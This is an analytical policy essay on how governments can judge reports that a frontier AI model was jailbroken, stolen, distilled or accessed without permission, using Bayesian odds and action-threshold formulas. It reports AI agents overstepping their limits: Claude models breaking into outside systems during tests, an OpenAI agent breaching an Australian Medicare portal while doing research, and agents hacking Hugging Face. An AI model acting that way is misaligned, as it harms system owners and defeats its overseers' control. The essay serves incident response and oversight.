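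Even a willing developer can miss things in its own logs. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its cyber-security tests for cases where its models had broken into outside systems. It announced three incidents about a week later, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. On 9 September it disclosed a fourth, which the first review had missed, according to TECH+'s *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), a Japanese news report. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, puts the number of transcripts scanned at 481 million. These were the company's own tests, and it knew roughly what it was looking for. An intruder posing as an ordinary customer would be harder to find, so a developer's assurance in the first week that its logs are clean deserves only limited weight. Anthropic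 planned to have METR, an outside evaluation group, review the incidents independently, but that takes longer.

Sometimes there are no logs to search. Some business customers don't want Anthropic to keep their conversations, and *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automatic monitoring for misuse. An investigator who arrives a month after an incident would presumably have only what the monitoring flagged at the time.

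### Imitations and stolen copies

Investigators can look for evidence of distillation in the developer's logs and in the suspected imitation. The logs may show large numbers of accounts that send similar prompts or share payment details. Testers can also question the suspected model and look for behavior that the original shows and unrelated models don't, such as the same odd mistakes or the same invented answer to a meaningless question. Such similarities can mislead, because the web contains a lot of text written by popular models, and a new model trained on that text will reproduce some of their behavior even if its developer never distilled them. Testers therefore need to compare the suspected model with others that nobody suspects. They can do this in days if the suspected model is public, but they can't do it if the owner keeps the model private.

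Theft of the weights is easy to confirm if the copy turns up. Investigators can compare its weights with the original's, and billions of matching numbers can't be a coincidence. But a foreign intelligence service that stole a model would probably keep it hidden. Investigators would then have to rely on an informant on the thief's side, or on signs such as a large overnight transfer or an account that opened the weight files for no clear reason.

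Proving that no theft took place is much harder, because the developer would have to show that no copy left by any route. Its records cover only the routes it monitors, and it keeps them for a limited time. A thief can send the files out in small pieces over several weeks, an employee can carry out a drive, and an intruder with enough access can edit the records. Anthropic also offers Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the relevant records may belong to those companies. A false report of theft can therefore stay unresolved for years.

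Researchers from the company Cathedral showed in October 2026 how much such a denial depends on the developer's own monitoring. Their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents reached job offers and internal messages, among other things, according to AiSeek's news summary, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that it shut off the access the same day and that the researchers had not reached the weights. The claim about the weights is probably true, since a sales database has no need to connect to the servers that hold a model. But Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected "some" of the activity before the researchers reported it, so it is unclear how much the monitoring missed.

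### Turning evidence into a probability

Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that someone has stolen a particular model's weights. This starting figure is called the prior. Then a report of a theft arrives, and they judge that such a report is ten times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. That multiple is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, tells them to multiply the odds by it. The odds of theft were 2 to 98, so they become 20 to 98:

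$$\frac{2}{98} \times 10 = \frac{20}{98}, \qquad P(\text{theft} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{20}{20 + 98} \approx 17\%$$

The report has raised the probability of a theft more than eightfold, but the odds are still about five to one against it. This result depends heavily on the prior. If officials had started at 10%, the same report would have raised their estimate to 53%, and if they had started at 0.5%, to about 5%. People may therefore disagree about whether to believe a report because they disagree about how often such thefts happen.

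Evidence against the claim works the same way. Suppose the developer's monitoring would catch four thefts in five, and its records are clean. If the monitoring never raises false alarms, clean records are one-fifth as likely after a theft as without one. The odds of a theft fall from 20:98 to 4:98, or a probability of about 4%. That is still twice the 2% the officials started with. Searching the same records again would hardly help, because they wouldn't show anything the monitoring missed.

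Suppose a second newspaper repeats the report and cites the first. It would have done so whether or not the theft was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. An official who mistakes the second article for fresh evidence will multiply the odds by ten again and get 67%. Making the same mistake with a third article would bring the probability to 95%, up from the original 2%, even though all three articles rest on one source.

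This kind of repetition was common in June. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) passed on Semafor's single-source report about the China-linked group. FutureSearch later estimated about a 20% chance that such a group had gained meaningful access to Mythos. Another story spread after Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the head of the NSA had told him Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traced the headlines back to that one second-hand remark and found no published incident report or technical bulletin behind it. The remark deserves some weight because both men were well placed to know, but the headlines repeating it are not additional evidence.

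A second source helps if it has its own evidence of the event, such as a cloud company that saw the same transfer arrive or a newspaper with its own informant. For each new report, officials should ask who saw the event first-hand.

### What a source stands to gain

A source's interests affect the likelihood ratio because they change how likely the source is to report something false or keep quiet about something true. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. Each row starts from a prior of 2%.

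| Who reports the theft | Chance of a report if there was a theft | Chance of a report if there was none | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral security company | 50% | 5% | 10 | 17% |
| A competitor of the developer | 60% | 20% | 3 | 6% |
| An agency that wants tighter controls | 60% | 12% | 5 | 9% |
| An investor in the developer | 30% | 1% | 30 | 38% |

The investor is the most believable source because a report would cost it money. It might keep quiet about a real theft, but it has little reason to invent one. A competitor's report deserves less weight, even if the competitor is honest, because people who hope to find something tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as support for it.

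Some sources fit more than one row. Amazon, for example, is an investor in Anthropic but also trains models that compete with Anthropic's. It also matters whether a source volunteered its report, because a company that answers a question has had less opportunity to choose its target than one that brings an accusation unprompted. An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune, as Nolan reported, that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks.

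A developer's denial also has a likelihood ratio. A developer will nearly always deny a false report of theft, and might well deny a true one, perhaps because it doesn't yet know about the theft. If the chance of a denial is 95% when the report is false and 60% when it is true, a denial lowers the probability of theft from 17% to about 11%. Clean records lowered it to 4% in the earlier example, so officials should ask for records as well as a statement.

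A source's motives matter little when anyone can test the claim. If CAISI runs Amazon's prompts and gets the same result, it no longer needs to ask why Amazon reported it. When the report is of stolen weights, there is usually nothing to rerun, so the source's motives matter more.

### Grading a jailbreak that works

Once testers have repeated a jailbreak, they have to decide how serious it is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon and other companies, and the government has given feedback. Anthropic published an early version after Fable 5 returned. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* cites a Politico report that Anthropic was already working on a standard with the White House on 18 June, while Fable 5 was still offline.

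The draft spells out what earns a low or a high score on each of its four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The output matches an expert's work, or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
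| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise, for instance because a fix will take a long time, but can't lower.

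The same jailbreak can score differently at different times. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds no capability.

Going by Anthropic's own tests on weaker models, Amazon's jailbreak would probably score very low on this scale, almost entirely because of the first criterion.

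Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to this kind of arrangement in general. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate how severe a successful jailbreak is. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and in his experience the developers listen to findings but dispute their severity. Both writers still support the CJS project and want other developers to join it.

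The draft answers part of the objection by making the criteria public, so anyone who has the prompts can redo the scoring and say where the developer went wrong. The rule against lowering a level is less useful because it doesn't correct a score that was too low to begin with. A developer could get a low score for capability gain by comparing models only on the easy flaws in a report. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, but a hostile group may have found it independently without the developer knowing.

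The draft also names no outside arbiter. Anthropic has promised to start work on the worst jailbreaks immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but does not say who confirms it. If the developer confirms it, a grade that is too low could also delay the fix.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert, and publishing figures on how often developers overrule the expert's grade. They eventually want an independent clearing house to do the grading, modelled on the centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the grading, using four criteria that CNAS proposes. One criterion, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or keeps working through a long autonomous task. Anthropic's draft has no direct equivalent and probably should have one, because serious cyber-attacks take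 many steps.

Government graders also have interests, since an agency that has just helped take a model offline won't be eager to find that the jailbreak was trivial. It may be best for the developer to score first, because it can start within hours, and for CAISI or AISI to score the same prompts separately and publish both results. In June, that would have shown whether the government and Anthropic disagreed about the capability gain, the breadth or both.

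## What do false alarms and delay cost?

A government that acts on a false report needlessly takes a useful model away from people, but waiting for proof may give an attacker time to do more harm. Most of the evidence on the harm done by acting comes from the June 2026 shutdown, the first time a government order had taken a publicly available frontier model offline. Anthropic and the administration still disagree about whether the order was a false alarm, but customers lost the same access either way. The shutdown is therefore a fair guide to the harm done by a precautionary withdrawal, in which a model goes out of use before anyone has confirmed the report.

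### What customers and Anthropic lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly 19 days. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the company's objection to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That is probably how many people could have used Fable 5. Anthropic has not said how many did so in the three days before the order. Anthropic kept all its other models running, so customers could move their work to Opus 4.8 the same evening, and for most the shutdown was probably a nuisance. An order against a model that companies had been building on for a year would do much more damage.

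Anthropic has not published a figure for its lost sales, which may have been small. According to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, the company had planned to include the new models in paid subscriptions for only two weeks before charging extra. AI developers typically lose money on their most powerful models at first, so the shutdown may have spared Anthropic some of those losses. But the company later gave subscribers full access to Fable 5 until 12 July, which suggests that the shutdown mostly postponed them.

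Later accounts don't establish how much Anthropic lost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz thought this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and blamed unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and problems with how Fable 5 retains customers' data. The quarter began on 1 July, the day Fable 5 came back, so its figures might reflect customers who stayed away afterwards, but they can't show sales lost in June.

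The closest thing to a measure of investors' reaction is the price of a contract that let traders bet on Anthropic's shares before the company went public. *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5* reports that the price fell 3.7% after the order. FeedBagel's *Anthropic pre-IPO shares drop 3.7% after US government orders shutdown* puts the outstanding bets at about $8.6 million, far too small a market to price a company that a recent funding round had valued at $965 billion (Fortune, 2026). The drop therefore does not show that Anthropic lost 3.7% of its value, or about $36 billion.

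Forecasters expected the damage to come from uncertainty. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) left its central estimate of annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. Its pessimistic estimate of the company's market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. The feared delay did not happen, and Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks before the forecast's central date.

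Other predictions concern the whole American industry. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned clients that if the restriction proved more than temporary, businesses couldn't rely on a model that somebody might switch off. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to look for alternatives, including Chinese models with public weights, which no US official can turn off. Both spoke within days of the order, and nobody has since published a count of customers who left.

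### What defenders lost

The order also took a security tool away from the government. Some NSA analysts learned on 19 June that they would lose Mythos, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which break into government networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, also lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. One of Defense One's two unnamed sources said the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under other arrangements.

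Mythos had evidently been useful for this work. A US official told the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (*Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). That account also casts doubt on Senator Warner's more dramatic claim that Mythos broke into nearly all classified systems. The Economist's defence editor wrote that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood the NSA's director, who was describing an authorised test.

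The loss may have been brief. Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organizations that included federal agencies, though it is unclear whether the NSA's red teams were among them. Other parts of the military had less to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that the Department of War, which includes the NSA, said in mid-June that it had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models.

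Private security teams complained about the order in the open letter to Lutnick. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including at least 26 current and former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. Alex Stamos, who once ran security at Facebook, led the group. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), their main argument was that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The signatories also said Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws.

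Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, wrote that the letter's two claims contradict each other. If other models are as good as Fable 5, defenders could have switched to them and lost little. If Fable 5 is much better, defenders lost more, but officials also had more reason to worry about a jailbreak. The signatories could reply that many models can handle the simple task in Amazon's report while Fable 5 is better at harder ones, but the harder tasks are the ones that worried the government.

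The claim about attackers is easier to defend if attackers have substitutes that defenders can't use. A bank may forbid its staff to put source code into a Chinese model, but a criminal gang has no such rule. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders and not attackers. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the difference was over 19 days. Fable 5's safeguards also limited what defenders lost, because they were so strict that, according to the letter, security people joked about them on launch day. Most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

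Lost time still matters, because it can't be recovered. In the same month, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier models could change the threat from cyber-attacks within months. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, said in August that they had "a limited window" to strengthen their defences. If that window were six months, 19 days would be about a tenth of it. But only teams without an adequate substitute for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would have lost that time, and there is no public count of the flaws they would have fixed.

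### What foreign governments lost

Government agencies, banks and businesses in the other four Five Eyes countries lost access without warning, according to it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate*. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting and British companies were testing. The model was three days old, so pilots and tests were to be expected, and no hospital appears to have reported harm to a patient. Nolan reported that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

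The alarm was real, but its practical effect is harder to establish. The European Commission had proposed measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology earlier that month, and dozens of European governments and companies were already leaving American suppliers or planning to. The shutdown was a vivid example of the risk of depending on those suppliers, but there is no published estimate of how much more anyone has spent on alternatives because of it.

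### The case that a short outage was a small price

Officials said little about how they weighed these costs, though Sacks said the problem should be "easily resolved". Later events nevertheless support the order fairly strongly. The government withdrew a model that hardly anyone yet depended on, and its predecessors stayed available. The model returned in less than three weeks with a filter against the reported technique, and Anthropic then went public earlier than forecasters expected. If Mythos had found weaknesses in classified systems, a few weeks to repair them before anyone else could use the same abilities might well have been worth the disruption.

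However, nobody knew on 12 June that the outage would be short. On 18 June, FutureSearch's central forecast for Fable 5's return was 22 July, with about a one in ten chance that it would stay off beyond January 2027. A fair judgment of the decision has to include the risk of those longer outages.

The order's benefit is also uncertain. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* cites Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI's cyber division, who observed that hackers already buy American identities to reach restricted models. A ban that applied only to foreigners would have missed those hackers. Switching the models off for everyone did stop them, so the most disruptive version of the order probably also gave the most protection. How much protection it gave depends on what Fable 5 offered an attacker beyond other models, which is still unsettled.

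### Harms that grow and harms that are complete at once

Waiting for better evidence does a lot of harm with some kinds of compromise and almost none with others. While a jailbroken model stays online, attackers can keep using it, so the harm accumulates. As an invented example, suppose ten attackers use a technique every day. They will have had 30 attacker-days of use after three days and 70 after a week. If the technique is spreading and the number of users doubles daily, the totals are 70 after three days and 1,270 after a week. This is why it matters so much whether a jailbreak is public. A government can usually wait a few days for testing if only the finder and the developer know the technique, but it shouldn't wait that long if the technique is on a popular forum.

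The harm from unauthorised access also grows with delay, because the intruder can do more with each day of use. The same is true of distillation, although later answers probably teach the imitator less than early ones. A tampered model harms more of its ordinary users the longer it runs.

A response to theft of the weights can come too late within hours. Copying two terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. An incomplete copy is probably of little use, so cutting the connection in the third hour could prevent nearly all the harm. Cutting it in the fifth hour prevents none of it, because the thief already has the whole model and the developer can't recall it.

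Delay still does some harm after a theft is complete. The thief can pass on copies, the weakness that let the thief in stays open to others, and organisations that might be attacked with the stolen model don't know to prepare. Switching off the hosted model reduces none of these harms, so an alleged theft of weights, though alarming, is a poor reason to withdraw the model immediately unless the copying is still going on.

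Patching can make some of the harm from a jailbreak reversible. If an attacker has used a model to write an attack on a piece of software, the attack won't work against anyone who installs a fix in time, though the fix doesn't help people the attacker has already robbed. Withdrawing a model over a false alarm is also only partly reversible. The government can restore access, but it can't undo a break-in that a security team would have used the model to prevent, and the withdrawal becomes less reversible the longer it lasts.

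### Late notice of the Medicare breach

A case from Australia shows where time is lost when a warning comes late. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after OpenAI asked it to research medical spending. The agent misbehaved without any outsider having jailbroken, accessed or stolen it, so this was not a compromise. But the Australian government faced the same difficulty as it would in a compromise, because the developer held the evidence.

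Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages that the government released to parliament to trace how Australian officials learned of the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to a mailbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Agency staff confirmed the underlying flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

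OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for as many as 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, but it then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australians. The government took another nine days to get the warning to the people who coordinate such responses. A law requiring prompt reporting would have shortened the 29 days, but not the government's nine. It would have shortened the 54 only if it also required developers to look for such incidents sooner.

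The direct harm seems to have been small. The agent retrieved some non-public data, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The more serious consequence of the delay was the risk that someone else would use the same flaw. For 88 days after the agent found the flaw, the agency had not confirmed that it existed. There is no public evidence that anyone else used it.

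Services Australia was right, at least, to begin hardening its systems on 14 September, the day before it confirmed the flaw. A company has little reason to invent a confession, and hardening a portal that turns out to be sound wastes little time or money.

The late notice also had political consequences. In November, Albanese's government announced a regulator that can penalise AI companies for not "rapidly" reporting cyber-security incidents. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. One of these is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government has not released the review.

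OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face as well. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew of it. A government that relies on developers to report attacks will sometimes hear from the victim first.

### What a stolen or unrestricted model would be worth

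To estimate the cost of delay, a government would need to know what an attacker gains. The available figures don't appear to include an estimate of what a current frontier model's weights would sell for, or of what a criminal or a foreign state could earn with a model like Mythos 5 that had no safeguards.

Training costs, company valuations and usage fees are all poor guides to the damage a stolen model could do. RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4 is what a thief would have saved by stealing a 2023 model. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation covers its staff, customers and future models, none of which come with a stolen copy. Anthropic charges $50 for a million tokens of output from its Mythos-class models, so a thief who generated a billion tokens would avoid a bill of only $50,000. A serious attacker could pay that, but a stolen copy is attractive because nobody monitors its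 use or blocks any requests.

How much an attacker would gain from that freedom depends on the model. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. If he is right, a jailbreak that released the full abilities of Mythos would be much more valuable than the one Anthropic described. The value of a stolen model would also depend on the thief's computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, and a gang with a few rented servers could run only a tiny fraction as many copies as Anthropic can. A large state would be less limited.

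Even a good estimate of the attacker's gain would not measure the harm to society. A gang that shuts down a hospital for a modest ransom may cause losses many times larger than its profit.

### Who bears the costs

Nobody has measured most of these costs in money. The table lists who would bear each one, whether it is reversible, and what figures exist.

| Mistake | Who bears the cost | What they lose | Can it be reversed? | Published figures |
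|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Customers | Access to the model, and work in progress | Access yes, lost time no | Length of the outage, but not the number of users or hours lost |
| False alarm | The developer | Sales and investors' confidence | Mostly | A 3.7% fall in a very small market, but no figure for lost sales |
| False alarm | Security teams, including the government's | Time to find and fix flaws | No, if an attacker gets there first | None |
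| False alarm | Other American developers | Customers who want a supplier that Washington can't switch off | Slowly, if at all | Predictions only |
| False alarm | Foreign governments | Service, and money spent on alternatives | Service yes, money no | None |
| Delay over a live jailbreak or intruder | Victims of the attacks it helps | Data, money and services, with more victims each day | Patches prevent new attacks but don't undo old ones | None |
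| Delay while thieves copy the weights | The developer, and anyone the thief attacks | Control of the model | No, though the thief's head start shrinks as other models catch up | Training cost of an older model, but no estimate of the harm |
| Delay in reporting a breach | The owner of the vulnerable system and its users | Protection while the flaw stays open | The flaw yes, an intrusion no | 83 days from breach to notice in the Medicare case, but no cost in money |

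## How sure should a government be before it acts?

A government that hears of a compromised model needs an action threshold for each measure it might take, meaning the lowest probability of compromise at which that measure is worth taking. The threshold depends on the measure's drawbacks and how much harm it would prevent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of how thresholds differ. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want to be almost certain of lung cancer before prescribing chemotherapy.

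### The action threshold

The calculation uses five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the report is true;
- *H* is the harm that follows if it is true and the government does nothing;
- *e* is the share of *H* that the measure would prevent;
- *K* is what the measure costs whether or not the report is true;
- *F* is the extra cost if the report was a false alarm.

If the government does nothing, its expected cost is *pH*. If it acts, it pays *K* for certain. It also suffers the harm that the measure fails to prevent, (1 − *e*)*H*, with probability *p*, and pays *F* with probability 1 − *p*. Acting costs less than doing nothing when

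$$K + p(1-e)H + (1-p)F < pH$$

Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{K+F}{eH+F}$$

The numbers below are invented. The units could be millions of dollars.

| Measure | H | e | K | F | Act when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that attackers are exploiting through a jailbreak | 500 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 7% |
| Withdraw a model after thieves have copied its weights | 500 | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 86% |
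| Take a cheap step, such as suspending a few suspicious accounts | 500 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4% |

A report with a 17% chance of being true, like the security company's warning in the earlier example, easily justifies the cheap step. It also justifies withdrawing a model that attackers are still exploiting, but not one whose weights they have already copied. The two cases differ only in the share of the harm that withdrawal would prevent. If that share fell below 4%, the threshold would exceed 100%, and withdrawal wouldn't be worth its cost even if the report were certainly true.

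If the suspicion about China in June 2026 concerned SK Telecom, withdrawing the models could prevent almost none of the harm, because Anthropic had already ended the company's access. In that case, it hardly mattered how probable the suspicion was.

The jailbreak was a different problem because both sides agreed that it worked. With *p* close to 1, the formula reduces to whether *eH* exceeds *K* or, on the invented figures, whether the harm exceeds 25 units. The government and Anthropic disagreed about *H*, so more certainty about *p* would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, every model can be jailbroken, and a government that withdrew models for that reason alone would withdraw them all.

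Officials therefore have to be clear about what *p* refers to. The usual medical version of the formula assumes that the probability of a disease is independent of the stakes, and *The threshold model revisited* deals with cases where it isn't. An official who thinks a reported jailbreak sounds trivial might lower both *p* and *H* for that reason, counting one doubt twice.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, apply the same formula to a doctor choosing between watching a patient and treating aggressively. They divide the loss from treating a healthy patient by the sum of that loss and the gain from treating a sick one. In the first row of the table, a needless withdrawal loses 30 units and a necessary one gains 380, so the threshold is again 30 divided by 410, or 7%.

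People who issue warnings for a living use similar ratios. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on teams that monitor computer networks, assumes that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so it recommends escalating any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) sets a threshold of 50% for a moderate hazard, 25% for a severe one and 20% for an extreme one. The last threshold implies that missing an extreme event is only four times as bad as a false alarm, which seems low for a disaster. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) favours acting while the risk of collapse is still fairly low, because a failure usually does far more harm than a closure. It also cautions that its threshold holds only for the losses it assumed. That caution matters more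 for AI, because nobody has measured most of the losses involved.

An official who can't estimate *p* can still calculate the threshold and ask whether *p* is likely to be above it. Security analysts call this break-even analysis. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes it as finding the lowest threat probability at which a policy's benefits equal its costs. RAND used the method for a rule on entering the United States by land because it could not tell from the available data how much terrorism the rule would prevent. The White House budget office recommends it for regulations whose benefits are hard to quantify. The office revised its guidance in 2023 but returned to the 2003 version in February 2025, according to Dudley.

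In *Breaking Bad*, Farber (2014) doubts that break-even analysis makes hard decisions much easier. Officials who can't estimate a probability may be no better at judging whether it exceeds 7%. He also thinks the method encourages them to see only a choice between one proposal and nothing. He cites a US rule against prison rape, which passed its break-even test so easily that commentators asked for a stricter version. The Justice Department refused to adopt one.

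His objection about all-or-nothing choices applies to the table above. When *p* is 17%, withdrawing a model under attack has an expected loss of 45.3 units, compared with 85 for doing nothing and 43.5 for the less disruptive step. Withdrawal beats doing nothing once *p* reaches 7%, but it doesn't beat the less disruptive step until *p* reaches about 18%. A measure should therefore have to beat the best of the less disruptive alternatives.

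### When to check first

The formula so far assumes that the government must decide now, but often it can wait for a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, gave doctors two thresholds instead of one. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without waiting for a test above the upper one.

Suppose that a one-day check will show for certain whether the report is true, and that a day's delay loses *L* units of harm that withdrawal would have prevented. Withdrawing immediately wastes *K* + *F* if the report is false. Waiting loses *L* if it is true. The government should therefore withdraw before checking only when

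$$p > \frac{K+F}{K+F+L}$$

If the delay loses 20 units, this threshold is 30/50, or 60%. If it loses 200, the threshold is 30/230, or about 13%. A government with a report that is 17% likely to be true should therefore check first in the 20-unit case and withdraw immediately in the 200-unit case, although the report passes the simple 7% test in both. Counting the check itself as a loss of one unit also sets a minimum probability below which checking is not worthwhile. With a loss of 20 units from delay, checking is worthwhile between about 0.3% and 58%, which would cover most uncorroborated reports.

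A cheap step can also reduce the loss while the check runs. The last row of this table assumes that it halves the loss.

| Response to a 17% report of a live jailbreak | Expected cost if a day's delay loses 20 | Expected cost if it loses 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Withdraw at once | 45.3 | 45.3 |
| Take the cheap step only | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Check for a day, then withdraw if the report is true | 23.8 | 54.4 |
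| Take the cheap step while checking, then withdraw if the report is true | 23.1 | 38.4 |

The combination has the smallest loss of any response in both columns. That result depends on the invented numbers, and a small step that did nothing to slow the attackers would lose its advantage. But it suggests that officials who consider only withdrawing or waiting may be overlooking a better option.

The 60% figure also assumes that a mistaken withdrawal causes the full loss of 30 units. If the government could be trusted to restore the model the next day, limiting the total loss to 5 units, it could withdraw the model before checking any report that was more than 20% likely to be true. Officials who argue for a brief precautionary outage are relying on that quick restoration. The outage in June lasted nearly 19 days, so their argument needs a firm date for restoring access.

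Real checks are rarely decisive, and those that couldn't change the decision aren't worth waiting for. In the earlier example, a developer's denial left the probability of a theft at 11%, while clean records lowered it to 4%. If the threshold for a measure is 7%, only the records are worth waiting for.

Checks can also give graded results, since a jailbreak may work on two attempts in twenty or on nineteen. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the standard medical thresholds treat a graded result as either positive or negative, and that doctors who rely on them will test too little. If the same is true of reports about AI models, checking is worthwhile over a wider range than the calculation above suggests.

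The harm from a day's delay depends partly on how long the measure takes to work. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models this for intelligence analysts who must either raise an alert now or wait for more signals. In the model, a warning that arrives too late for the planned response counts as a miss, even if it is correct. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 less than five hours after the letter arrived, so officials had little need to order the withdrawal early to allow for preparation. They would have had much less time to wait if the response had needed a week's work.

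Blum and Paté-Cornell tried the model on the weeks before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The probability of any particular attack was fairly low, but the possible losses were so large that the model might still have given commanders useful warning. They also found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence was itself evidence, which analysts misread at the time. Missing information could also be evidence in a suspected theft. For example, a gap in a developer's logs is more suspicious if the logging system had never failed before. A government may therefore learn something by waiting, even if no new report arrives.

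### A low threshold means many false alarms

A government that acts on weaker evidence will catch more real compromises but also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which grew out of engineers' work in the 1950s on picking out faint signals from background noise, deals with this trade-off. It distinguishes between how well an observer can tell signals from noise and how much evidence the observer requires before responding. Better evidence improves the observer's ability to tell them apart, while changing only the amount of evidence required reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

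In this example, officials receive 200 reports over several years. They put the chance that a report is true at 2% for 100 of them, 10% for 50, 30% for 30 and 70% for 20. If these ratings are accurate, 30 of the reports are true. The table uses the same costs as before for a live jailbreak: 120 units for acting on a true report, 30 for acting on a false one and 500 for ignoring a true one.

| Withdraw when the rating is at least | True reports acted on | True reports missed | False alarms | Total cost |
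|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 | 16 | 6 | 9,860 |
| 30% | 23 | 7 | 27 | 7,070 |
| 10% | 28 | 2 | 72 | 6,520 |
| 2% | 30 | 0 | 170 | 8,700 |

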